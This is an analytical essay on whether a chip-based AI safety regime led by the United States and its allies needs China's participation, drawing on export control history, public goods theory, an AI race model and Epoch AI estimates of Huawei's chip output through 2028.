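# Whether an AI Safety Regime for Compute Must Include China While Chinese Chip Output Stays Small

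## What the claim says and what a regime would have to achieve

In AI policy, compute is the processing capacity, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A small number of firms design these chips, make them and build the machines that make them, and nearly all of these firms are based in the United States or in places friendly to it. Researchers who worry about dangerous AI have proposed that governments use this concentration to track the chips and attach safety conditions to using them in large numbers. A safety compute regime is a binding set of such rules.

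Suppose the United States adopted a regime like this together with the states that supply chips and chipmaking tools (the "covered bloc"). A Chinese AI company would be an "uncovered developer", free to train any model its chips allow. Some people think this hardly matters as long as China makes so few chips, and others think it could make the regime fail.

### Why chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons for governing AI through its hardware. First, a large cluster of chips is hard to hide because it fills a building the size of several football fields and draws as much power as a town. Second, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Third, anyone can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, few firms make them.

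The other ingredients of AI are much harder to control. A published algorithm is easy to copy, and Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. They also admit that an inspector who finds a data centre still can't tell what is running inside it unless the owner monitors the machines and reports.

A covered bloc that wanted the whole supply chain would need the governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Nvidia, an American firm, had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (the usual type of AI chip) when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The other designers in *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, are the American firms Google, Amazon and AMD, and China's Huawei. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips.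 It depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists Tokyo Electron in Japan and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Cymer as essential equipment suppliers. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are the main makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

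Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and outside China three American ones dominate: Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Counting chips and training runs

Chips differ a lot in speed, so a raw count is misleading. The usual unit is instead the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy. It is based on chips' specifications, and a chip with slow memory or poor connections to other chips can perform much worse in practice.

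It also matters whether a figure refers to the stock of chips already in use or to the chips made in a year. The world's cumulative stock had passed 15 million H100e when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Later, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. The same page shows the computing power of chips sold per quarter growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's output makes up 60% of all the computing power ever made (1 − 1/2.5), and the latest two years' output makes up 84%. If a country stopped acquiring chips tomorrow, its share of world compute would fall sharply within a few years, but it would still have all its current chips and they would still work. Much of the argument about China depends on whether one cares more about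 its share of world compute or the chips it already has.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus cluster can perform 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic with 200,000 chips, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. If a developer gets half of that in practice, 1,000 such chips need 23 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 100,000 chips need the same time for 10²⁶. Regulators like to measure runs in FLOP because they can then write a training threshold into law, a run size above which duties or bans apply.

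### The export controls so far

The United States already restricts China's access to chips. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and put strict controls on the equipment and software for making them. To prevent stockpiling, it made the rules enforceable before the public comment period ended, according to the GAO (2024), the audit office of Congress.

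Nvidia responded with chips that fell just under the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the A800 and H800 were its A100 and H100 with the connection between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the department changed the test to cover a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20. On 2 December 2024 the department extended the controls to HBM, with country-wide limits that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists first among eight major changes.

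Since then, policy has loosened in some ways and tightened in others. In August 2025 the department approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for licensed sales to China, including a cap on shipments of a product there at half of what its maker ships to American customers. On 19 November 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, published an interim rule on chips that foreign firms use remotely. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need US licences for advanced chips. The new restrictions exempt systems that online retailers and social media companies use. This exemption could be large, depending on how officials interpret it, because Alibaba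 and ByteDance are in those businesses and also develop AI.

These controls affect who gets chips but don't regulate how American developers train or test models, so they are not a safety regime for compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield's description of them as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", but points out that they only work if somebody can check how buyers use chips after the sale, spot shipments through third countries and stop the rental of equivalent machines. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

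### The claim, and three objections

The case for a bloc going ahead without China rests on two observations. The first is that China makes few advanced AI chips. The think tank IFP expects even Huawei's peak production to fall well short of demand inside China. The second is that frontier AI, meaning models as capable as the strongest at a given date, needs a great many chips. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models has doubled roughly every six months since 2010. The developers who can reach the frontier are therefore the ones with access to the bloc's chips, so rules for the bloc govern most frontier development.

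Current holdings are consistent with this. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI says it believes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had the most compute of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026. All five are American, though Epoch AI says it knows the American industry better. It estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China.

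The conclusion follows from those two observations only if China cannot make up for its small output by buying, smuggling or renting chips. The danger must also lie at the frontier, so that regulators can safely ignore a developer some distance behind it.

One objection is about efficiency. The amount of compute that it takes to reach a given capability keeps falling as methods improve, and Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that this could substantially lower the compute that dangerous AI requires. A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose the bloc stops at some capability level, and the training run behind that level used R times as much compute as an uncovered developer can put into one run. Suppose also that the compute needed for that level falls by a factor g each year, while the uncovered developer's own compute grows by a factor h. Its catch-up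 time in years is then

T = ln R / (ln g + ln h).

With invented numbers, a developer facing a tenfold gap (R = 10), with efficiency tripling every year (g = 3) and no new chips (h = 1), would catch up in 2.1 years. If it also doubled its compute every year (h = 2), it would take 1.3 years. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could shorten either figure. Both figures depend on the bloc having stopped. If the bloc's developers keep going, they can use the better methods too, on more chips, and the gap may never close.

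Another objection is that small domestic output is weak evidence of how many chips China already has or can reach. Chinese firms bought the H800 while it was legal, and DeepSeek used it for its language model. The Congressional Research Service also notes that Huawei used third-party design firms to get its own AI chips made at TSMC, and that China's 2020 antitrust terms oblige Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. Renting is even harder to detect because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, a supercomputer's location does not show who uses it.

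Covering "most of what matters" may not be enough if even one developer is left out. If a single badly built system could do irreversible harm, a regime that covers 95% of the world's compute has not removed 95% of the danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, and fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. They argue that if only the cautious stop, the others will carry on.

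A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that the lone developer still needs enough chips, and that small Chinese output would keep it from getting them. Whether that reply works depends on the other two objections, which concern how many chips are enough and how fast that number falls. The defender might also hope that the bloc's stronger systems could contain a weaker one built outside. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about such defence, partly because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

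### What the regime is for

People who argue about whether China must join often have different regimes in mind. The goal might be to make the leading developers act safely, to pause development for a limited time, or to prevent anyone anywhere from building a dangerous system.

Safe conduct is the most modest of these aims. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, for example, required American companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A regime with this aim has to bind the leading developers. As long as those are American companies, Chinese membership adds fairly little, though a trailing developer can still release a model that helps criminals. China's membership would matter more if its developers caught up, or if the duties slowed the bloc's own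 developers enough that they lost the lead.

Whether a pause must include China depends on how long the pause has to last. Barnett and Scher write that a domestic pause may be enough in the short term if the American lead is large enough, but that China has to be part of the pause from the start if the lead is small or absent. A domestic pause can last about as long as the catch-up time, which chip controls lengthen by keeping R high and h low. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the United States, stopping alone, might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could stop first and use a short lead like this to negotiate a wider halt, and that what it gave up by stopping would show other governments that it was serious. China could then join later, but a long pause would still need it.

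Prevention is far more demanding. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt binding only the United States and China, without global enforcement, would fail within a couple of years as the next developer caught up. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allows no more than 16 H100e in one place outside monitored sites. At the speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach that training limit. Whether such a rule works depends on how much compute is beyond the regime's reach, compared with how much a dangerous system needs, and hardly at all on China's share of world compute.

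Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as a reason for setting the thresholds low. Someone who wants prevention as much as they do could still leave China out for now if they believe that amount is far beyond what any Chinese company could use in the next decade, but not if they believe it is close to what the largest models Chinese companies can already train require.

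## Theories of when one non-member can undo an agreement

Negotiators of treaties on fish, disease and the ozone layer had to deal with countries that didn't join long before AI safety was a concern. Economists treat what such treaties supply as public goods, meaning that one country's use leaves no less for the others and no country can be excluded. Because a country benefits even if it contributes nothing, each is tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. How much harm one free-rider does depends on how the countries' efforts combine.

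### Three ways efforts combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three cases in 1983, which Varian illustrates with city walls in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In the total effort case, the city's safety depends on the wall's overall strength, so every builder's work counts. In the weakest link case, attackers climb over the lowest point, so only the laziest builder's stretch matters. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, so a single good builder is enough.

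Scott Barrett, who studies international agreements, applies the distinction to countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because a disease that survives in one country can spread again. Discovering how to make a polio vaccine is a best-shot good, because one country's discovery serves everyone.

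Suppose countries A, B and C contribute 60, 35 and 5 units of effort.

| How efforts combine | All three contribute | C drops out | C stays and A doubles its effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (the sum) | 100 | 95 | 160 |
| Weakest link (the minimum) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Best shot (the maximum) | 60 | 60 | 120 |

C's absence removes 5% of the good in one row, all of it in another and none of it in the third. People who argue about whether a small player matters are often assuming that different rows apply.

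In Varian's model, each party weighs the cost of its own effort against its share of the benefit. Under total effort or best shot, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, because extra effort by the others would be wasted. If parties' costs vary, adding parties makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

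One non-member can undo an agreement that needs everybody, but a weakest-link good also gives people less reason to cheat, because someone who shirks loses the good along with everyone else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free-riding would be rarest under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed it.

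Barrett's test for disease eradication is whether the last country with the disease would gain by eliminating it once every other country has. If it would, countries only need to coordinate. If it wouldn't, they are in a prisoners' dilemma, where each does better by defecting even though all would gain if all cooperated, and somebody has to enforce the agreement. Smallpox met the test because the last country would save its future vaccination costs. The campaign still nearly failed. It needed about $100 million in outside aid, and voluntary contributions came in slowly, although the United States alone stood to gain $150 million a year.

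Whether the Chinese government would want to stop developing AI once everyone else had stopped depends on what it expects to happen if it continues. It would want to stop if it believed that the next step would probably kill everyone, but it would have more reason to continue if it expected the last remaining developer to dominate the world. So a weakest-link danger gives China a reason to join only if its leaders also see the danger that way.

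### Which kind of good is AI safety?

AI safety involves several kinds of public good. The research group AI Impacts (2016) classes the technical problem of making very capable AI safe as a best-effort good, like defence against asteroids. It classes refraining from seizing AI's benefits for one country as "mutual restraint", a category Barrett added later for goods such as nuclear non-proliferation, which countries supply by not doing something. Agreements to exercise such restraint are hard to enforce. AI Impacts considered a future in which governments run AI development, so its conclusions apply only loosely to companies.

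If the regime's aim is safe conduct by the leading developers, best shot and total effort describe most of it. The bloc can pay for safety research without Chinese help, and everyone can use what it publishes. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether powerful states might form a "privileged group", which gains enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. It adds that a state acting alone may provoke its rivals to race, and that some safety work also makes AI more capable, so the bloc may not want to share it. Publishing a method also doesn't make a Chinese company spend the money to use it. But if each careless developer does limited harm, the harms add up roughly as emissions do, and a bloc with most of the developers can prevent most of the harm.

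A pause is a weakest-link good, meaning that its length depends on whichever country would end it soonest. Without China, it lasts only until China catches up, and further American restraint does not extend it. Even a distant runner-up therefore limits how long a pause can last, but its lag may be long enough for a short one.

Prevention resembles the pure weakest-link case, but how closely depends on how likely an uncontrolled developer is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if left alone. The total risk is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Rules that make four of them perfectly safe reduce it to 10%, which removes about three-quarters of the danger even though the fifth developer stays outside the rules. If each developer's chance is instead 90%, the same rules reduce the total only from nearly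 100% to 90%. The claim that one developer outside defeats the regime therefore depends on that chance being high, and people who put it at 10% should not accept the claim as it stands.

The number of actors who could undo an agreement also matters. A review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* observes that climate policy can succeed without Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little to matter. Preventing dangerous AI doesn't require Monaco's consent either, as long as Monaco has no large cluster of chips. Only those who can gather enough compute to build dangerous AI could undo an agreement, and there will be more of them if the amount required falls.

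### The race model

Safety rules may also slow the bloc down, which could let the non-member build powerful AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of race between AI teams.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

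Take the version in which teams know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage over the runner-up Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping just below s − Δ, which gives an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind gives s(1 − e). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, and can be completely safe once its lead is at least e. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 lowers that chance to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 eliminates it.

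This result favours a bloc with a large lead and shows what it could gain by binding its own companies. Suppose two American teams have capabilities of 1 and 0.95, a Chinese team has 0.6, and e is 0.5. Without a regime, the American teams race each other. The leader's advantage is 0.05, its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If a regime sets the same safety level for both American teams, the lead that matters is the 0.4 over the Chinese team. The regime can then require a safety level of 0.8, which reduces the chance of disaster to 20%, even if China hasn't signed.

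Now suppose the regime requires complete safety instead. The best American score falls to 0, so the Chinese team can win with a safety level just under 0.6. It will prefer to win, because winning is worth almost 0.6 and staying behind is worth only 0.5. The chance of disaster rises to about 40%, twice what it was under the laxer rule. In this model, a regime without China can increase the chance of disaster by being too strict, while a regime with all three teams could require complete safety.

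Other results support inclusion more directly. When nobody knows anyone's capability, teams choose a safety level of s = μ/(en) as long as that is below 1, where n is the number of teams. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to address the number of teams is to encourage them to merge, although extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. They also recommend lowering enmity through trust and joint projects. Chip controls may widen the lead, which would make the leader safer, but they may also increase enmity, which would make it less safe. Under the formula Δ/e, controls that double both leave the leader no safer.

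For the same two teams, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows both teams' capabilities. This is a problem for a regime that works by counting chips, since the counts would reveal information about capability. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

In the model, the race ends when the first AI works, and the losers never build theirs. That assumption makes sense if the winner can control what happens next. If it can't, the Chinese team builds its own AI later with whatever precautions it likes, and the bloc's lead only delays this. Teams also can't choose to stop, so the model is more useful for thinking about safe conduct than about a pause or prevention. A reader in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, objected that developers may need a certain amount of safety for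 their systems to work in the real world at all. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021), a later literature review, concludes that AI races aren't necessarily dangerous and could bring useful AI sooner, but that they become dangerous when a developer's interest in speed diverges from everyone's interest in safety.

### Participation clauses and leakage

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is Barrett's main example of a treaty that dealt well with non-members. Under its minimum-participation clause, it took effect only once at least 11 countries, with at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of these chemicals, had ratified it. This protected early signatories from having to make the cuts alone. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so once most countries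 had joined, staying out meant losing most of one's trading partners for them. From 1990 the richer members paid developing countries' extra costs of complying.

How much participation a treaty requires before it enters into force matters a great deal. Once Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, it could enter into force without the United States, and Barrett expected that, as a result, it would make no material difference to greenhouse gas concentrations. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) includes a threshold in its model of AI researchers, who decide whether to accept the burden of following a proposed norm.

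A compute safety regime would easily satisfy a Montreal-style entry-into-force clause based on two-thirds of the world's compute without China. That might be fine if the regime's goal is safe conduct. If the goal is prevention, share of compute is the wrong criterion, and a better clause would list every state whose developers could cross the danger line, however little of the world's compute it has.

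Environmental treaties can also cause leakage, in which members' emissions cuts raise their industries' costs and some production moves to countries outside the agreement. If members cut 100 tonnes and outsiders emit 30 more, global emissions still fall by 70 tonnes. When countries' efforts add up in this way, going ahead without everyone can be well worth it. Before the Montreal Protocol, the United States stood to gain 65 times its costs by making the treaty's cuts alone and 170 times if others joined, according to US Environmental Protection Agency figures cited by Barrett.

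AI development could also leak out of the bloc if strict rules push researchers, investors and customers towards Chinese companies. Those companies would still need chips to make full use of the added talent, money and demand, so small Chinese output limits this leakage, provided the bloc controls its chip exports and rentals.

The analogy with climate treaties does not hold for the harm an outsider can do with the capacity it already has. Every tonne of carbon adds to warming, so a country with 5% of the world's emissions can undo only a small part of what a climate treaty achieves. A developer with 5% of the world's compute could do all of the harm the regime is meant to prevent, or none of it, depending on whether 5% is enough to build a dangerous system.

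An AI pause may be more like a tuna fishing agreement than a carbon agreement. The better a fishing agreement protects the fish, the more an outsider gains by sending in its boats. Similarly, a country gains more by continuing AI development as others hold back. Barrett describes how the Atlantic tuna convention imposed trade restrictions on such outsiders with limited effect, because a country with a big home market or other buyers could withstand them. China also has a big home market, and the United States already withholds many chips from it, so there is less left to threaten it with. Offering China chips in exchange for joining might work better than another threat.

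Treaty writers have sometimes limited the influence of non-members by regulating equipment. For decades ships cleaned their oil tanks at sea, and nobody could enforce limits on how much oil they released. A 1970s agreement required separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily see. Ports could turn away ships without them, and as more ports did so, shipowners had more reason to comply. By November 2003 the parties accounted for almost 97% of the world's shipping tonnage. Monitoring built into the bloc's chips could likewise cover buyers in countries that never signed, but not chips that China makes for itself.

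### If the danger comes later

Someone who accepts the weakest-link argument can still defend leaving China out for now. The best reply is that a trailing developer reaches the dangerous level later than the bloc would have, and by then the world may have better defences, such as more secure software, faster vaccine production or reliable methods for controlling AI. Barrett sees a similar shift towards defence with bioterrorism, where countries can't rely on each other to prevent an attack, so they spend more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. If one country's defence could protect everybody, the weakest-link problem would become a best-shot problem, and the bloc could solve it alone.

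This reply assumes that defences improve faster than the trailing developer does during the delay. A bloc that keeps building AI under safety rules can use its stronger systems for defence. One that pauses can still stockpile vaccines and fix software, but it gives up most of that advantage. The reply is therefore much stronger for safety rules than for a long pause.

Successful defence also depends on its costs relative to those of attack. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if the defender's costs are lower, relative to its stakes, than the attacker's. If they are higher, the defender has to make its full effort while the attacker keeps attacking. Getting the attacker to give up requires one that weighs the costs, which a developer that loses control of its system by accident isn't doing.

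Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, study contests in which the defenders are only as good as their weakest member and the attackers are as good as their strongest, so one attacker can be enough to win. If an AI system could do irreversible damage through the worst-protected laboratory or power grid anywhere, better defences inside the bloc would not prevent it.

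The reply is weakest against the danger Scher and colleagues have in mind, an AI far more capable than people. Defending against such an AI might require another about as capable, and the bloc would have to build it first and be able to trust it.

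## Estimates of how many AI chips China can make by 2030

How long a Chinese developer would trail the bloc depends on what chips the developer has. If the bloc stopped all exports, smuggling and rentals, the developer would have only the chips already in China and those China makes. Analysts estimate Chinese production from product teardowns, suppliers' accounts, satellite images and leaks, and their estimates differ considerably. The most detailed is Epoch AI's 2026 model of Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, which sells them under the name Ascend.

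### Epoch AI's model of Huawei

An AI chip combines high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Huawei needs both, so the scarcer part limits how many chips it can make. Epoch AI thinks that part is HBM. It therefore estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the HBM the company could get from each source, matching it to the chips it fits and calculating how many chips that would make.

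Half of the chips are 950PRs, which use no HBM. Epoch AI thinks their memory is close to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower than HBM. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory (DRAM), already produces LPDDR in quantity.

Another large group of chips depends on old foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, subtracts what went into earlier chips and finds enough left for 280,000 of the older Ascend 910C. HBM smuggled in 2025 is enough for another 150,000. The 950DT needs newer HBM, which comes from smugglers and two Chinese firms, CXMT and the smaller XMC.

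Epoch AI counts each 950 as about half an H100e. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, puts the 910C at 0.76 H100e. The last column multiplies chip counts by these values.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
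| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, which differs slightly because of rounding. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, or 23 million H100e. On these estimates, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so their total computing power is a little under 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that share reaches 6%.

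Some of these entries are much more certain than others. The total is consistent with a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Epoch AI, that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The smuggling figures are close to guesswork. Epoch AI looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and assumed that the excess came from selling HBM to China at $15 a gigabyte. Without any smuggling, the total would be 230,000 chips lower.

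Analysts also disagree about whether the 950PR uses HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* lists 112 GB of HBM on the Huawei card that uses this chip, and Huawei advertises its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. Epoch AI infers that the chip uses slower memory because it has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and because a purported photo shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM. If Huawei's label is accurate, somebody is supplying HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI doesn't count as HBM chips, and HBM supply limits China's chip output less than it appears to.

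Epoch AI's estimate could also be too high. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume, and it found no confirmed production at XMC. Removing the 240,000 chips that use Chinese HBM would lower Huawei's 2026 total by only 120,000 H100e, but the rapid growth that Epoch AI expects afterwards would be in doubt.

### Why memory runs out before processors

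SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's logic dies. It cuts them from wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across, which each have room for about 140 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950. Each 950 needs two dies. If half the dies on a wafer work, one wafer is enough for 35 chips, and 1.5 million chips a year need about 3,600 wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. SMIC also makes phone processors and has other customers, but it could still make far more Ascends than Huawei can equip with memory. By the same forecast, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

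Stacking the memory dies in HBM is difficult. In late October, Hess (2026) reported in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's most advanced HBM was usable. South Korea's SK Hynix manages about 70%. If CXMT could match that, it would get nearly three times as much HBM from the same wafers.

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make if it had only Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis figures in which the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM grow from 5,000 a month in late 2025 to 30,000 a month in late 2026 and 100,000 a month by late 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, because other Chinese designers want some too. It also assumes a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. On these assumptions, Huawei makes about 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia makes nearly 100 million. Huawei's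 share stays around 1% or lower throughout.

This 1% leaves out chips that don't use HBM, so it understates China's total output without foreign memory. In 2026, Chinese memory of every kind is enough for 990,000 Ascends, or about half a million H100 equivalents, which is 2% of Nvidia's output.

If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, the gap between its total computing power and Nvidia's depends on how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power each gets from a gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total is nearly 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much HBM in 2028 but to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would make its total about 100 times Huawei's. More memory closes much of the gap, but Huawei's weaker chips then start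 to limit its computing power.

Chinese AI chips are weaker largely because of the manufacturing limits of SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC prints its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser than its current best.

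Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, the Ascend 960 and 970. Most of that improvement has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Huawei could use larger dies, but these are more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a process that produces 70% working dies at the size of a phone processor produces only 12% at 800 square millimetres, near the largest die a factory can print. Huawei can instead use several smaller dies, as it did in the Ascend 950, but this makes assembly harder. If the plan works, the Ascend 970 will come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived.

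### Why published shares disagree

DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) gives Chinese companies about 13% of the world market in 2026, counting AI chips from all Chinese vendors against a world total of about 16 million. Epoch AI's figure of under 4% compares Huawei's computing power with Nvidia's, so both figures can be right.

| What is compared | Chinese output | Compared with | Ratio |
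|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, 2026 (Epoch AI) | 1.5 million from Huawei | 5.9 million from Nvidia | 25% |
| Number of chips, 2026 (DIGITIMES) | 2.12 million from all Chinese vendors | about 16 million worldwide | 13% |
| Computing power, 2026 (Epoch AI) | 880,000 H100e from Huawei | 23 million H100e from Nvidia | under 4% |
| Memory bandwidth, Chinese HBM only, 2028 (Epoch AI) | Huawei | Nvidia | 3.2% |
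| Computing power, Chinese HBM only, 2028 (Epoch AI) | about 1 million H100e from Huawei | nearly 100 million H100e from Nvidia | 1% |

Chip counts overstate China's capacity because a Chinese chip has much less computing power than an Nvidia chip. Nvidia's lead over Huawei is smaller in memory bandwidth, which often matters more than computing power when a model is generating text. Computing power is the better measure for large training runs, but it overstates what Huawei's customers get in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers.

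Epoch AI's model leaves out Chinese designers other than Huawei. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of the Chinese market, with Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon behind it. If all 2.12 million Chinese chips were on average as fast as Huawei's, they would equal about 1.25 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's output and a smaller share of the world's. China's share stays small even with these companies included, partly because they draw on the same scarce HBM. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026, according to CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a Russian account of Reuters reporting. Buyers seem to be taking everything these companies can make.

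Foreign factories make some Chinese-designed chips. Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Other designers have used foreign factories under a rule that let the factory certify that an order was allowed. The American rule of November 2026 ends this self-certification, and TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. If the pauses last, these companies will need SMIC's wafers as well as CXMT's memory.

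Forecasts of Chinese self-sufficiency measure the share of China's AI chips that are made domestically, not how many China can make. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports a UBS estimate that Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Morgan Stanley forecasts 76% by 2030, according to index.vn. A country can reach 90% simply by losing its imports, so neither number is a forecast that China will catch up.

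### How earlier forecasts fared

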